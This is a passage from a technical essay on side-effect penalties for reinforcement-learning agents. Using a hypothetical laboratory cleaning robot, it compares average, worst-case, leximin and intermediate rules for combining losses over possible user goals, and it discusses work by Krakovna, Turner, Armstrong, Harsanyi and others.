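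A small weight may be enough when helping takes little reward from the agent that helps. In a building game from the 2021 preprint, two agents act at the same time and share one key. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key at any weight above 1/90. Above a weight of 1, it lets the second agent use the key first. Its own reward then falls from −25 to −33 and the second agent's rises from −33 to −25, so the total stays the same. In a version where the agents take turns, higher weights lower their average reward, because the first agent hauls materials for the second and loses more than the second gains.

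### Limits of the evidence

All of these experiments used small grids without chance events. Training the learner and the other agents for the doll experiment took about half a minute. The doll's six value functions were equally probable, so none was as unlikely as the laboratory's dust goal, and the experiment can't show how either rule treats a goal with a probability of 2% or one in a million.

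The agent also had the correct distribution from the start, because Alamdari and colleagues had trained the other agents beforehand and used the resulting value functions. They say they didn't try to obtain a realistic distribution, and they warn that an agent with an inaccurate one may fail to accommodate others or actively harm them. They also mention that different agents' rewards can have very different scales. This is a problem for any rule that combines value functions, but especially for the minimum, because a single value function with large negative values can determine the result.

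The doll experiment couldn't have produced an agent that refuses to act, either. Agent 1 lost reward on every step until it left the grid, so waiting forever was the worst thing it could do. And because the worst-case function had no baseline, agent 1 could get more reward by making things easier for whoever was worst placed. The laboratory robot, by contrast, can wait without losing reward, and the best it can do under a worst-case penalty is to avoid the penalty.

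### Later experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents under both the average and worst-case rules and compared their side effects. In 2024 Alamdari and colleagues restated the three functions and proposed variants that favour whoever is worst off, but they ran no new experiments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty that averages the negative changes over several value functions, with a stepwise baseline, so it belongs with the expected-loss penalties. Yang and colleagues left the bystander out of the assistant's training objective and measured the harm afterwards, so their training used neither rule. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* applies to one known harm.

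The most distinctive rule in this later work can give a higher score to an outcome with a worse worst case. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot to increase a person's power to reach many possible goals, without information about which goal the person had. They square the probability that the person will reach each goal, then add up the squares. If the person has a 50% chance of reaching each of two goals, the sum is 0.5. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the sum is 0.82, although the average chance is the same and one goal is much harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham chose squares because they wanted the robot to prefer reliable outcomes to gambles.

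Their test was a small grid in which a locked door separated the person from some of the possible goals. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Opening the door makes some goals easier and none harder, so a plain average would probably have led to the same behaviour. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) turn the preference into an axiom that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must count as an increase in the person's power. The laboratory robot would then accept a lower chance of a user finding intact samples in exchange for an equal gain in the chance of finding a free bench, if the free bench was already more likely. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of the theory to a companion paper.

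## Why does guarding the worst-affected goal leave an agent almost unable to act?

Under the worst-case penalty, the laboratory robot waits because of the dust goal, which has a probability of 2%. If the designer deleted that goal from the list, the largest loss under careful cleaning would be 2 instead of 40, and the robot would clean carefully with a score of 20.

A longer list makes this more likely, because adding a goal can raise the largest loss but never lower it. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of ruining any given goal, independently of the others. With 10 goals, it has a 90% chance of ruining none. With 100 goals the chance is 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. The average loss stays at about 1% of a full loss however long the list gets.

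### One lost state counts as much as a million

Consider a list with a goal "reach state s" for every state that would still be reachable if the agent waited. Relative reachability averages the losses over a list of this kind. With the maximum in place of the average, the penalty is

max over s of max(0, R(baseline → s) − R(now → s)).

Let R be 1 for any state the agent can still reach, however long that takes, and 0 for any other. The penalty is then 1 if an action puts any state out of reach and 0 if it doesn't, so it measures only whether the action did something irreversible. An action that puts a million states out of reach causes a loss of 1 for a million goals, but it gets the same penalty as an action that causes that loss for one goal.

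One goal on the list is enough to produce this result, namely reaching the baseline state itself. If the agent can get back to the baseline state, it can go on from there to everything that was reachable before, so no goal has lost anything. If it can't get back, the goal of being in the baseline state has lost everything. The penalty is therefore exactly

1 − R(now → baseline).

This also holds when R is lower for states that take longer to reach. Going through the baseline state is one way to reach s, so R(now → s) is at least R(now → baseline) times R(baseline → s). No goal can therefore lose more than the baseline goal. The formula is the older measure that Krakovna and colleagues wanted to replace, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to a reference state. In the laboratory, the dust goal corresponds to the baseline goal, since it is a wish to find the dust exactly as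 it would be if the robot had waited.

If R falls with time, the penalty does depend on how long a reversible action takes to undo. If R falls by 1% per step, the penalty is about 0.10 for an action that takes ten steps to undo and about 0.63 for one that takes a hundred.

Because of this identity, the box experiment from 2018 also tests the combining rule. When the starting state is the baseline and only drops count, the two penalties that Krakovna and colleagues compared are the largest loss and the average loss over the same list of goals. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best. The average loss led to near-optimal behaviour. With the largest loss, even the best weight scored 0, the same as pushing the box into the corner. The other two baselines gave the same result. The experiment used a small grid with one box, but it compares the two rules as penalties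 for harm alone, which the doll experiment couldn't do.

### Inert or unrestrained

In most real environments, every action changes something permanently. A robot that crosses a floor wears down its wheels and moves dust, and it can't put every grain back. If the list has a goal for each such detail, all with the same maximum loss M, then every action except waiting has the penalty M. Each of these actions scores r(a) − λM, and waiting scores 0.

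The weight λ now determines only whether the agent acts. If λM is greater than the best available task reward, every action scores below zero and the agent waits. If λM is smaller, the agent acts, and because the penalty lowers every action's score by the same amount, it picks the action with the highest task reward, just as it would with no penalty.

A third cleaning method shows how bad this can get. The laboratory robot can also flood the room with solvent, which earns a task reward of 31 but ruins the bench, the sink, the samples and the dust, so every goal loses 40. The table shows the scores at a penalty weight of 0.7.

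| | Task reward | Largest loss | Score with largest loss | Average loss | Score with average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 31 | 40 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| Quick clean | 30 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 27.2 |
| Careful clean | 22 | 40 | −6 | 2.76 | 20.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case penalty, the robot floods the room because that earns one more unit of task reward than quick cleaning. At a weight of 0.8, it waits. The average penalty isn't strict enough to save the freezer at this weight, but it ranks the solvent far below the other two ways of cleaning.

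Lindner and colleagues describe the same two outcomes in chaotic environments, where a tiny disturbance can grow until the whole state differs from the baseline. Even ordinary movement then counts as a large deviation, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is small. A small weight won't prevent the agent from causing a hurricane, because the penalty is no larger for a hurricane than for any other change in the weather. Describing the world in coarser terms would hide some irrelevant differences, but they point out that small disturbances can also affect coarse features, and that an advanced system might develop finer ones. They expect the problem to be worse for agents that predict the consequences of their actions in more detail.

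Another of their examples shows that penalties other than the maximum can have this effect. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. If the penalty has a high weight, the system leaves the plant idle, and if the weight is lower, it may run a reaction that produces little waste by mass, most of it toxic. Any penalty that doesn't rank actions by how harmful they are can have this effect. The maximum always has it when every action causes the same largest loss.

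*RLVP* reports that when agents were trained on penalties alone, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, while agents trained without any penalty kept making progress. When every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them, so only the penalty distinguishes one attempt from another, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting. These penalties were for specific forbidden acts, and an averaged penalty could cause the same collapse, so the result isn't evidence against worst-case penalties in particular. It is a reason not to start with a penalty weight so high that the task reward hardly matters.

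### Goals that are already lost

The worst-case function of Alamdari and colleagues, which has no baseline, fails in a different way. An impossible goal, such as using the microscope that the laboratory doesn't own, has an attainable value of 5, which can hide the harm to all the other goals.

A higher weight doesn't help here. The doomed goal adds the same constant to every action's score, so the robot still takes the action with the highest task reward. It would flood the room with solvent even at a weight of a million. The other goals affect its choice only if their values can fall below 5.

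Long lists usually contain both hopeless and fragile goals. As a list grows, the version with a baseline tends to stop the agent from acting, and the version without one tends to let it do anything.

A poorly chosen baseline can also cause this masking. In the sushi experiment of Krakovna and colleagues, the belt keeps moving, so the agent can never return to the starting state. With that state as the baseline, the older measure was always at its maximum of 1, and the agent behaved much as it would have with no penalty. The penalty did nothing to protect the sushi, but the outcome happened to be good in this environment because an agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, while one under relative reachability took it off the belt.

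### Comparing the second-worst loss as well

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests in one decision, offers a possible repair. The leximin rule compares two options by their worst outcomes. If those are equal it compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. For the robot, the designer sorts each action's losses from largest to smallest:

- careful clean: 40, 2, 2, 2
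- quick clean: 40, 40, 0, 0
- solvent: 40, 40, 40, 40

The first numbers are equal, so leximin uses the second to rank careful cleaning first and the third to rank quick cleaning above the solvent. It can therefore rank options that the maximum treats as equal.

If every goal has the form "reach state s" and every loss is 0 or 1, leximin ranks actions the same way as an average that treats all goals as equally likely. Each action's losses, sorted from worst to best, are a row of ones followed by zeros. Leximin prefers the action with fewer ones, which is the one that puts fewer states out of reach.

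Waiting still ranks first because all its losses are zero. The robot will clean only if the decision also includes some task reward, but leximin gives a ranking instead of a number that the designer could subtract from it. The designer could apply leximin to each goal's whole score, the task reward minus the weighted loss. At a weight of 0.5, the worst scores are 11 for the solvent, 10 for quick cleaning, 2 for careful cleaning and 0 for waiting. Because the task reward has already broken the tie, leximin never compares the second-worst goals, and the robot floods the room.

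Handling the task reward separately works better. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general procedure for objectives ranked by importance. The agent finds the best it can do on the first objective, keeps every policy within a chosen tolerance of that, and uses the next objective to choose among them. If the task reward comes first with a tolerance of 10, all three ways of cleaning remain, and leximin selects the careful one. If the tolerance is 5, only the solvent and quick cleaning remain, and the freezer thaws. Waiting would remain an option only with a tolerance of at least 31, so with either of these tolerances the robot cleans even when it shouldn't.

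Leximin is also sensitive to tiny differences in the largest loss. If the dust goal lost 40.1 instead of 40 under careful cleaning, leximin would choose quick cleaning on the first comparison. The robot would let the samples thaw to spare an unlikely dust investigator an extra loss of 0.1. A tolerance on the losses would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose its size.

Leximin also makes it difficult to plan over many steps. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that this equation doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks and that earlier methods for them were heuristics without guarantees. The objectives in their tasks have a fixed order of importance, whereas under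 leximin the order depends on the action, because different actions harm different goals most.

### A cautious planner that still moves

Planning for the worst case doesn't always stop an agent from acting. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that is uncertain about what its designer, Alice, wants. Alice writes a reward function with dirt and grass in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. The robot treats Alice's function as evidence about her wishes. Any reward function that would have led to the same behaviour in training fits that evidence equally well, including some that heavily penalise lava. The robot samples a set of these functions and looks for the route that does best under the least favourable of them.

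This robot avoided the lava, even in a test where Alice had forgotten that lava might exist and the robot had no category for it. The robot did less well when it first had to classify each patch of ground as one of the familiar types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

Their appendix explains why the robot doesn't stand still. Reward functions have no natural zero, so the planner needs a reference point. If one of two options counts as zero under every reward function, the robot picks that option unless the other is better under all of them. If the starting state is set to zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when very uncertain. If average behaviour in training is set to zero, it falls back on familiar kinds of route. This second reference point performed best in a preliminary comparison.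 *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with reference features as one way to make the planner cautious.

The laboratory robot's penalty measures losses relative to waiting. At a weight of 1, the robot cleans only if the task reward exceeds the loss to each goal individually, so one fragile goal is enough to block every way of cleaning. The terrain also helped the other robot, because lava covered about 5% of the test maps and the robot could usually go around it. By contrast, the laboratory robot cannot clean without disturbing the dust.

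### Can a penalty be value-free, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that better design can fully solve this problem. When Alexander Turner proposed an early version of AUP in 2018, Shah argued that a side-effect penalty can hardly have three properties at once: requiring no information about human values, ruling out every catastrophic plan, and leaving the agent able to do useful things.

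In Shah's simplest example, an agent can earn at most 1 from its task and gets a penalty of 2 for any action except waiting. This penalty requires no knowledge of values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never does anything. Shah pointed out that the penalty met nearly all the criteria Turner had listed for a good one. A heavily weighted worst-case penalty over an exhaustive list of goals is the same penalty in a more complicated form.

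In another example, Shah imagined that people cared enormously about humans staying better than machines at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo would then have been a catastrophe, and a penalty could hardly prevent it without some information about human values. Turner replied that human goals aren't like this. A machine can win at Go and still leave people able to switch it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals.

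*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) later made the same point with the example of an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. For that agent, tying a shoe is a catastrophe. Turner grants that human values are complicated and fragile, but argues that people's ability to get what they value is less delicate, because people who still have time, energy and resources can go on to create something good.

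Turner's claim about catastrophes, if right, is a reason to prefer the average to the worst case. A catastrophe that harms many goals produces a large average loss, while tying a shoe hardly changes the average. Under the worst-case rule, the shoelace goal alone can block an action as effectively as all the other goals together.

Turner also replied that nobody had yet named a task that an AUP agent couldn't do in some low-impact way, and that it was too early to call the combination impossible when he had worked on the method for only two months. He expected the agent to take people's approval into account, since they might switch it off if they disliked what it did. Shah answered that the more the method relied on approval, the more it depended on human values. He accepted that he hadn't proved his general claim.

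The derivation above shows that, under the worst-case rule, no weight makes the agent both safe and useful if the list contains every goal that anyone could have and all losses have the same ceiling. The designer can avoid this result by making a value judgement. Suppose the designer decides that disturbed dust is worth a loss of only 10. The worst-case penalty for careful cleaning falls to 10, the score for careful cleaning rises to 12, and the robot cleans carefully. But the designer has then decided that an investigator's interest in the dust matters less than a researcher's interest in the samples.

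Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that a designer might have to choose two of three things: large effects, no ready-made description of the world, and few assumptions about values. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was also less hopeful about using impact limits on very capable systems, because of competition around the "knob" that sets how much impact a system may have. Developers under pressure to get more useful work from their systems would be tempted to turn it up. With a saturated worst-case penalty, the agent would do no useful work until developers turned the knob up far enough that the penalty stopped restraining it.

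### When waiting is the right choice

Suppose there was a contamination incident in the laboratory yesterday and an investigator may come. The dust goal is now credible, and the robot can't undo the damage if it cleans. If it waits, it gives up some task reward today but can still clean tomorrow. Here a worst-case penalty correctly makes the robot wait, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how likely the investigator is to come.

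The worst-case rule also works well when the list is short and contains only goals that the designer takes seriously. Without the dust goal, the largest losses are 40 for quick cleaning and 2 for careful cleaning, and the robot cleans carefully at any weight between about 0.2 and 11. With the average, it does so only between about 6.3 and 11, so the worst-case rule is much easier to tune on this list. A designer can make the rule more manageable by dropping improbable goals or mixing the maximum with the average, but both steps depend on probabilities, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

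The defence of waiting also assumes that waiting is harmless, which can't be tested with the penalty. Because waiting is the baseline, its loss is zero for every goal by definition. Suppose the freezer's plug is loose and will fall out overnight unless the robot pushes it in. If the robot waits, the samples thaw, but the penalty is 0 because they also thaw in the baseline. If it pushes the plug in while cleaning carefully, it saves the samples, but this doesn't reduce a penalty that counts only drops, and the disturbed dust still adds 40, so the robot waits.

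A dangerous baseline can also excuse harm an agent causes by acting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

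## When does averaging sacrifice a rare but important goal?

The expected-loss penalty lets the laboratory robot work, but at a weight of 1 the robot cleans quickly and the frozen samples thaw. Under this rule, an agent gives up a goal when

λ · p · L < g,

where λ is the penalty weight, p is the goal's probability, L is its loss, and g is everything the agent gains by harming it. The gain can be extra task reward, or a lower penalty because other goals lose less.

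For the frozen samples, p · L is 0.08 · 40 = 3.2. The robot earns 8 more in task reward by cleaning quickly instead of carefully. It also avoids the loss of 2 that careful cleaning causes for the bench, sink and frozen-samples goals. Those goals have a total probability of 0.98, so avoiding the loss adds 0.98 · 2 = 1.96. The dust goal loses 40 either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The total gain is 9.96, about three times the expected harm to the samples. The same inequality explains why the mail-room agent shut out one possible user in five to save a few steps.

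### Adding harmless goals

Probabilities add up to 1, so each goal the designer adds takes probability from the others. Suppose the designer adds many goals the next user might have that cleaning doesn't affect, such as reading the noticeboard or borrowing a chair. If these new goals get 90% of the probability and the original four share the rest in the same proportions as before, the frozen-samples goal falls from 8% to 0.8%. The penalty falls from 4 to 0.4 for quick cleaning and from 2.76 to 0.276 for careful cleaning, so it hardly affects the robot's choice.

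This is correct if the designer has learned that most users come to read the noticeboard. It is a mistake if every goal gets the same probability, as in the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, because the probabilities then depend only on how many goals the designer wrote down. AUP, from Turner and colleagues, has a similar property. It divides the sum of the changes by a number that grows with each goal included, even if the action doesn't affect that goal.

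When all goals are given equal probability, the wording of the list can change what the robot does. If the laboratory's four goals have a probability of 25% each, the penalties are 20 for quick cleaning and 11.5 for careful cleaning. The scores are 10 and 10.5, so the robot cleans carefully. If the designer then replaces "use the bench" with two goals, "solder at the bench" and "write at the bench", each with the same losses as before, the laboratory is unchanged but there are now five goals at 20% each. The scores become 14 and 12.4, so the robot cleans quickly and lets the samples thaw.

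Heitzig and Potham sum over goals instead of averaging, and one of their axioms requires that adding an unreachable goal make no difference. A plain sum of losses likewise stays the same when the designer adds goals the robot doesn't harm, though it grows with every harmed goal on the list, including near-duplicates. Heitzig and Potham also warn that developers could end up with "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals. With an average, a developer could make the robot less restrained just by adding goals it doesn't harm.

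### Counting gains against losses

Some formulas, such as the expected future return used by Alamdari and colleagues, count gains in attainable value as well as drops. Suppose quick cleaning frees the bench sooner and raises the bench goal's attainable value by 7. The expected gain is 0.60 · 7 = 4.2, which exceeds the expected loss of 4 to the frozen-samples and dust goals. The penalty for quick cleaning therefore becomes a bonus of 0.2, and raising the weight only makes quick cleaning more attractive.

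Capping each goal's value at its baseline level removes the bonus. Penalising every change, as AUP does, also removes it, but counts the bench user's gain of 7 as damage. This raises the penalty for quick cleaning to 8.2, so the robot cleans carefully and spares the samples at any weight between about 1.5 and 8.

A weaker form of cancellation remains even when only drops count. Compared with careful cleaning, quick cleaning increases the loss for the frozen-samples goal by 38, or 3.04 after multiplying by the goal's probability. But it also reduces the loss for the bench and sink goals by 2 each, or 1.8 in total after the same weighting. In the average, these small reductions offset almost 60% of the increase for the samples goal.

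### Putting every goal on the same scale

A reward function has no natural unit. If the designer multiplies all its rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same but every loss becomes ten times as large. Designers therefore often put all goals on one scale. In the future-task method, each task gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal state and 0 otherwise. AUP's random rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Turner later analysed the AUP penalty as a sampled estimate of an average over reward functions with that range. Heitzig and Potham also measure goal attainment from 0 to 1, partly so that no "utility monster", a being whose utility has no upper limit, can dominate the total.

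A common scale also removes any information about which goals matter more. Suppose the samples are irreplaceable, so the frozen-samples goal should count ten times as much as in the original table. The loss to that goal is then 400 from quick cleaning and 20 from careful cleaning. Quick cleaning scores −2.8 and careful cleaning scores 17.8, so the robot cleans carefully. If the designer rescales this goal to the same range as the others, the losses return to their original values, and the robot cleans quickly and lets the samples thaw.

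Krakovna and colleagues expect simple all-or-nothing goals to be enough, because many complicated tasks break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact also keeps any task that needs both possible. The penalty can then reflect a thing's importance through the number of goals that depend on it. A freezer that many experiments need gets a lot of protection, but a single tube that one person needs desperately gets very little.

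### A larger penalty weight

In the example, raising the penalty weight fixes this only if the weight ends up between about 6.45 and 7.97.

| Penalty weight | Score, quick | Score, careful | The robot … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 19.24 | cleans quickly |
| 6 | 6 | 5.44 | cleans quickly |
| 7 | 2 | 2.68 | cleans carefully |
| 8 | −2 | −0.08 | waits |

The range is narrow because the weight multiplies every loss. Of the 2.76 penalty for careful cleaning, 1.8 comes from slightly inconveniencing people who want the bench or the sink. If the weight is high enough to protect the samples, the penalty for these inconveniences takes away more than half of the robot's task reward.

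In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set the weight as high as they could while still letting the agent finish its task. This procedure would work for the laboratory robot, which cleans carefully at weights just below 7.97. In general, the procedure selects the action with the most task reward per unit of penalty, which is 22/2.76 = 7.97 for careful cleaning and 30/4 = 7.5 for quick cleaning. These ratios are close, so a small change can reverse their order. If careful cleaning inconvenienced the three ordinary goals by 2.2 instead of 2, its ratio would fall to 7.44. No weight would then make the robot clean carefully, because it would clean quickly at any weight below 7.5 and wait at any weight above it.

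A higher weight undoes dilution if the new goals are harmless and the old ones keep their proportions. When the original four goals share only a tenth of the probability, the useful weights are ten times as high, between about 64.5 and 79.7. But the designer has to adjust the weight every time the list of goals changes. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified, and that belief doesn't depend on the length of the list.

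### A larger loss for the important goal

The designer can instead raise the loss for the frozen-samples goal alone. At a weight of 1, the robot cleans carefully if the loss from thawed samples is raised from 40 to more than 9.96/0.08 = 124.5. If the designer scales up the whole goal, including the small loss under careful cleaning, the robot cleans carefully when the loss from thawed samples is between about 129 and about 4,850. This range is much wider than the range of useful weights because the bench and sink losses stay small.

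But someone has to estimate how much the researchers value their samples. John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) describes how to infer such values from the risks people are willing to take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. A designer could similarly ask researchers whether they would accept the nuisance of careful cleaning, a loss of 2, to avoid a given chance of their samples thawing. A researcher who would accept it to avoid a 1.6% chance values the samples at 125 or more. At the designer's figure of 40, the nuisance is worth accepting only if the chance is at least 5%.

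The answers show how much a researcher values the samples compared with the nuisance, but they don't show whether the nuisance is as bad for a researcher as for someone who wants the bench. That comparison raises the problem of fairness between people, which a later section discusses.

A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to know that the freezer is worth asking about. A designer who knows this could penalise the robot for unplugging it, without listing any possible goals.

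If importance has no upper limit, averaging can also make the robot stop working, much as the worst-case rule does. Suppose the designer sets the loss from thawed samples at 130, and a contamination investigator then says that disturbed dust should have a loss above about 1,000. The robot waits, even though the dust goal has a probability of only 2%. A goal with a one-in-a-million probability would have the same effect if its loss were 20 million.

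### When giving up a goal is reasonable

If the numbers are right, quick cleaning is the better choice. Suppose the robot cleans on 100 evenings and the next users' goals match the probabilities exactly. With quick cleaning, it earns 3,000 in task reward and causes ten losses of 40, for a net total of 2,600. With careful cleaning, it earns 2,200 and causes 98 losses of 2 and two losses of 40, for a net total of 1,924. A designer who is unhappy with the quick-cleaning result probably thinks thawed samples should count as a loss of more than 40.

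The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent can devote itself entirely to one possible goal without making a mistake. In his example, a robot starts between two squares and can move one square per turn. One possible reward function gives it 1 for every turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being the true one and 49.9% to the right. To maximise the probability-weighted average of the two rewards, it goes left and stays there forever.

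Suppose two people each stand to benefit from one of the rewards and have to agree on a policy before they learn the odds. Both would choose to have the robot always serve the more probable reward, even though this seems unfair to the person who benefits from the right reward, which is almost as probable. Under that policy, each person has an even chance of benefiting on almost every turn. If the robot instead kept moving back and forth, it would spend half of its turns in the middle, and each person would benefit on only a quarter of the turns.

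Armstrong suggests that such outcomes still seem dangerous partly because the things people value usually have diminishing returns, while the two rewards in the example don't. When he made each extra turn in a square worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy was to keep returning to both squares, as long as both rewards had a nonzero probability. The result also depends on how the goals interact. If the robot can take a compromise position worth 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, it does so, because the average of about 0.6 is higher than the 0.501 it gets from the left square. But it will also take a position worth 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, which leaves the less probable reward lower than if the robot had done nothing.

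With diminishing returns, the last part of a loss hurts more than the first part. The designer could reflect this in the penalty by replacing each loss with its square divided by 40, which leaves a loss of 40 unchanged but shrinks a loss of 2 to 0.1. The penalty for careful cleaning then falls to about 0.9, while the penalty for quick cleaning stays at 4. The robot now cleans carefully at any weight between about 2.6 and 24.5. To make this adjustment, the designer only needs to know that ruining one person's work is worse than slightly inconveniencing several people, not that the freezer is special.

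In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong makes the related point that designers should put everything they know about human values into the quantity being averaged. In the paper's example, an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 features of the world. It knows five features that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Some of the uncertain features are "stiff", meaning that improving them takes 40 times as much of the budget. If the agent maximises the expected average of the 105 features people care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero.

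Armstrong then supposes that value is fragile, so an outcome is only as good as the worst of those 105 features. The agent still averages over its uncertainty, but now averages this minimum. If there are only a few stiff features, the agent mostly neglects them, at the risk that people care about one. If there are 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent raises them all. A softer version of the minimum would allow less cautious trade-offs.

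Armstrong's minimum covers things that people want at the same time, whereas the worst-case penalty covers alternative goals, only one of which is true. In the laboratory, a third of the people who want the bench might also need frozen samples for the same experiment. A free bench is useless to them if the samples have thawed, so they lose 40 from quick cleaning. This raises the average penalty for quick cleaning from 4 to 12, and the robot cleans carefully at a weight of 1.

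Turner and colleagues relied on connections of this kind when they proposed AUP. In their example, a factory machine can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it interferes with many objectives, probably including the unknown correct one. In later experiments, they found that an agent that preserved its ability to pursue one random goal also preserved its ability to pursue the true goal, which nobody had given it. A rare goal is therefore most at risk when it depends on something that no other goal needs.

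### Harsanyi's objection to the worst case

Harsanyi's essay mainly criticizes the maximin principle, under which people should choose the option with the best worst outcome. He imagines someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job would require a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, they must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

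Harsanyi's general objection to maximin is that it is irrational to let an unlikely event determine a decision no matter how small its probability is. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argues that this happens only when its choices have the highest expected utility, or close to it.

The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was criticising, objected to using probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replied that anyone who has to choose can't avoid them. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the same candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result had a probability of at least one half. Likewise, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

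This argument applies to the robot. If the other three goals keep their relative probabilities, an agent using the expected-loss penalty waits only if the dust goal has a probability above about 73%. A designer who estimates a 2% chance that an investigator will come, but chooses the worst-case rule, therefore makes the robot behave as if that chance were above about 73%. Harsanyi would hold the designer responsible for this implied probability as well as for the original estimate.

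Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not just from a mistake about decision theory. Those ideals concern how people should treat one another, so they matter less when the uncertainty is about what a single user wants.

### How reliable are the probabilities?

Harsanyi's argument shows that choosing a rule commits the designer to acting as if certain probabilities were true, but not that those probabilities are accurate. Under the average, the samples survive if p · L is more than 9.96, and the designer estimates it at 3.2. If the true probability and the true loss are both 1.8 times as high as estimated, the product is about 10.4 and the robot should have cleaned carefully. Errors of that size are easy to make when few users have the goal, because there are few cases from which to estimate either number.

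*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the distribution over reward functions as the designer's own uncertainty, and assumes that the designer could in principle write down the correct reward function if given enough time. On this account, a goal can have a low probability because the designer hasn't considered it carefully.

Marklund and colleagues also average an agent's performance over the possible reward functions, and they call the outcome catastrophic only if that average is lower than it would have been without the agent. An agent could therefore ruin everything that matters under one improbable reward function without causing a catastrophe by their definition, provided it did well enough under the others.

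A goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, so λ · p · L is zero for any weight and any loss. The agent will therefore harm that goal whenever it gains anything by doing so. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) proves a related result about objectives that mention only some of the things a person values. In its model, people always want more of each thing, but the world limits how much of everything they can have at once. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned thing is at its lowest possible level there, because otherwise the robot could give up a little more of it in exchange for something the objective mentions.

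The same work shows that an improvement in the robot's objective is a real improvement if the robot leaves everything the objective doesn't mention exactly as it was. A side-effect penalty is meant to ensure this, but a penalty averaged over a list of goals protects an unlisted goal only if that goal depends on the same things as the listed ones. The worst-case rule is no safer for unlisted goals, because it also leaves out every goal with a probability of zero. It does better only for goals that the designer listed but gave too low a probability.

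Armstrong regards this as the hardest part of his defence of averaging. Learning methods often favour simple reward functions, while the true one is probably complicated, so it may get too little probability or be missing altogether. He thinks an agent would be foolish simply to average in that situation. The better remedy is to give the true goal a higher probability, but this requires some idea of what it is. His second-best option is to make the agent treat the possible goals more equally than their probabilities justify.

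## Which rules lie between the average and the worst case?

At a penalty weight of 1, the laboratory robot lets the frozen samples thaw under the average and does not clean at all under the maximum. Several rules between these two give the worst-affected goals extra weight, and each has a setting that makes it more or less cautious. The table shows what the robot does across the whole range of each setting, at the same penalty weight.

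| Rule | Setting | Waits | Cleans carefully | Cleans quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail average | tail share | below 3.8% | 3.8% to 32.4% | above 32.4% |
| Adversary with a limited factor | largest factor | above 26.3 | 3.1 to 26.3 | below 3.1 |
| Mean mixed with the 10% tail | weight on the mean | never | below 0.77 | above 0.77 |
| Mean mixed with the maximum | weight on the mean | below 0.28 | never | above 0.28 |
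| Exponential weighting | t | above 0.230 | 0.070 to 0.198 | below 0.070, and from 0.198 to 0.230 |
| Worst case above a cut-off | lowest probability that counts | up to 2% | above 2%, up to 8% | above 8% |
| Maximum allowed loss, equal for all goals | limit | below 40 | never | 40 or more |

Under two of the seven rules, no setting makes the robot clean carefully. Even when a penalty lies between the average and the maximum, the robot can switch straight from waiting to thawing the samples as the setting changes.

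### Changing the tail share

The tail-average penalty is the average loss over the worst-affected share s of the goal distribution. In the laboratory it works out as follows:

- careful cleaning: 2 + 0.76/s, for shares of at least 2%
- quick cleaning: 40 for shares up to 10%, and 4/s for larger ones

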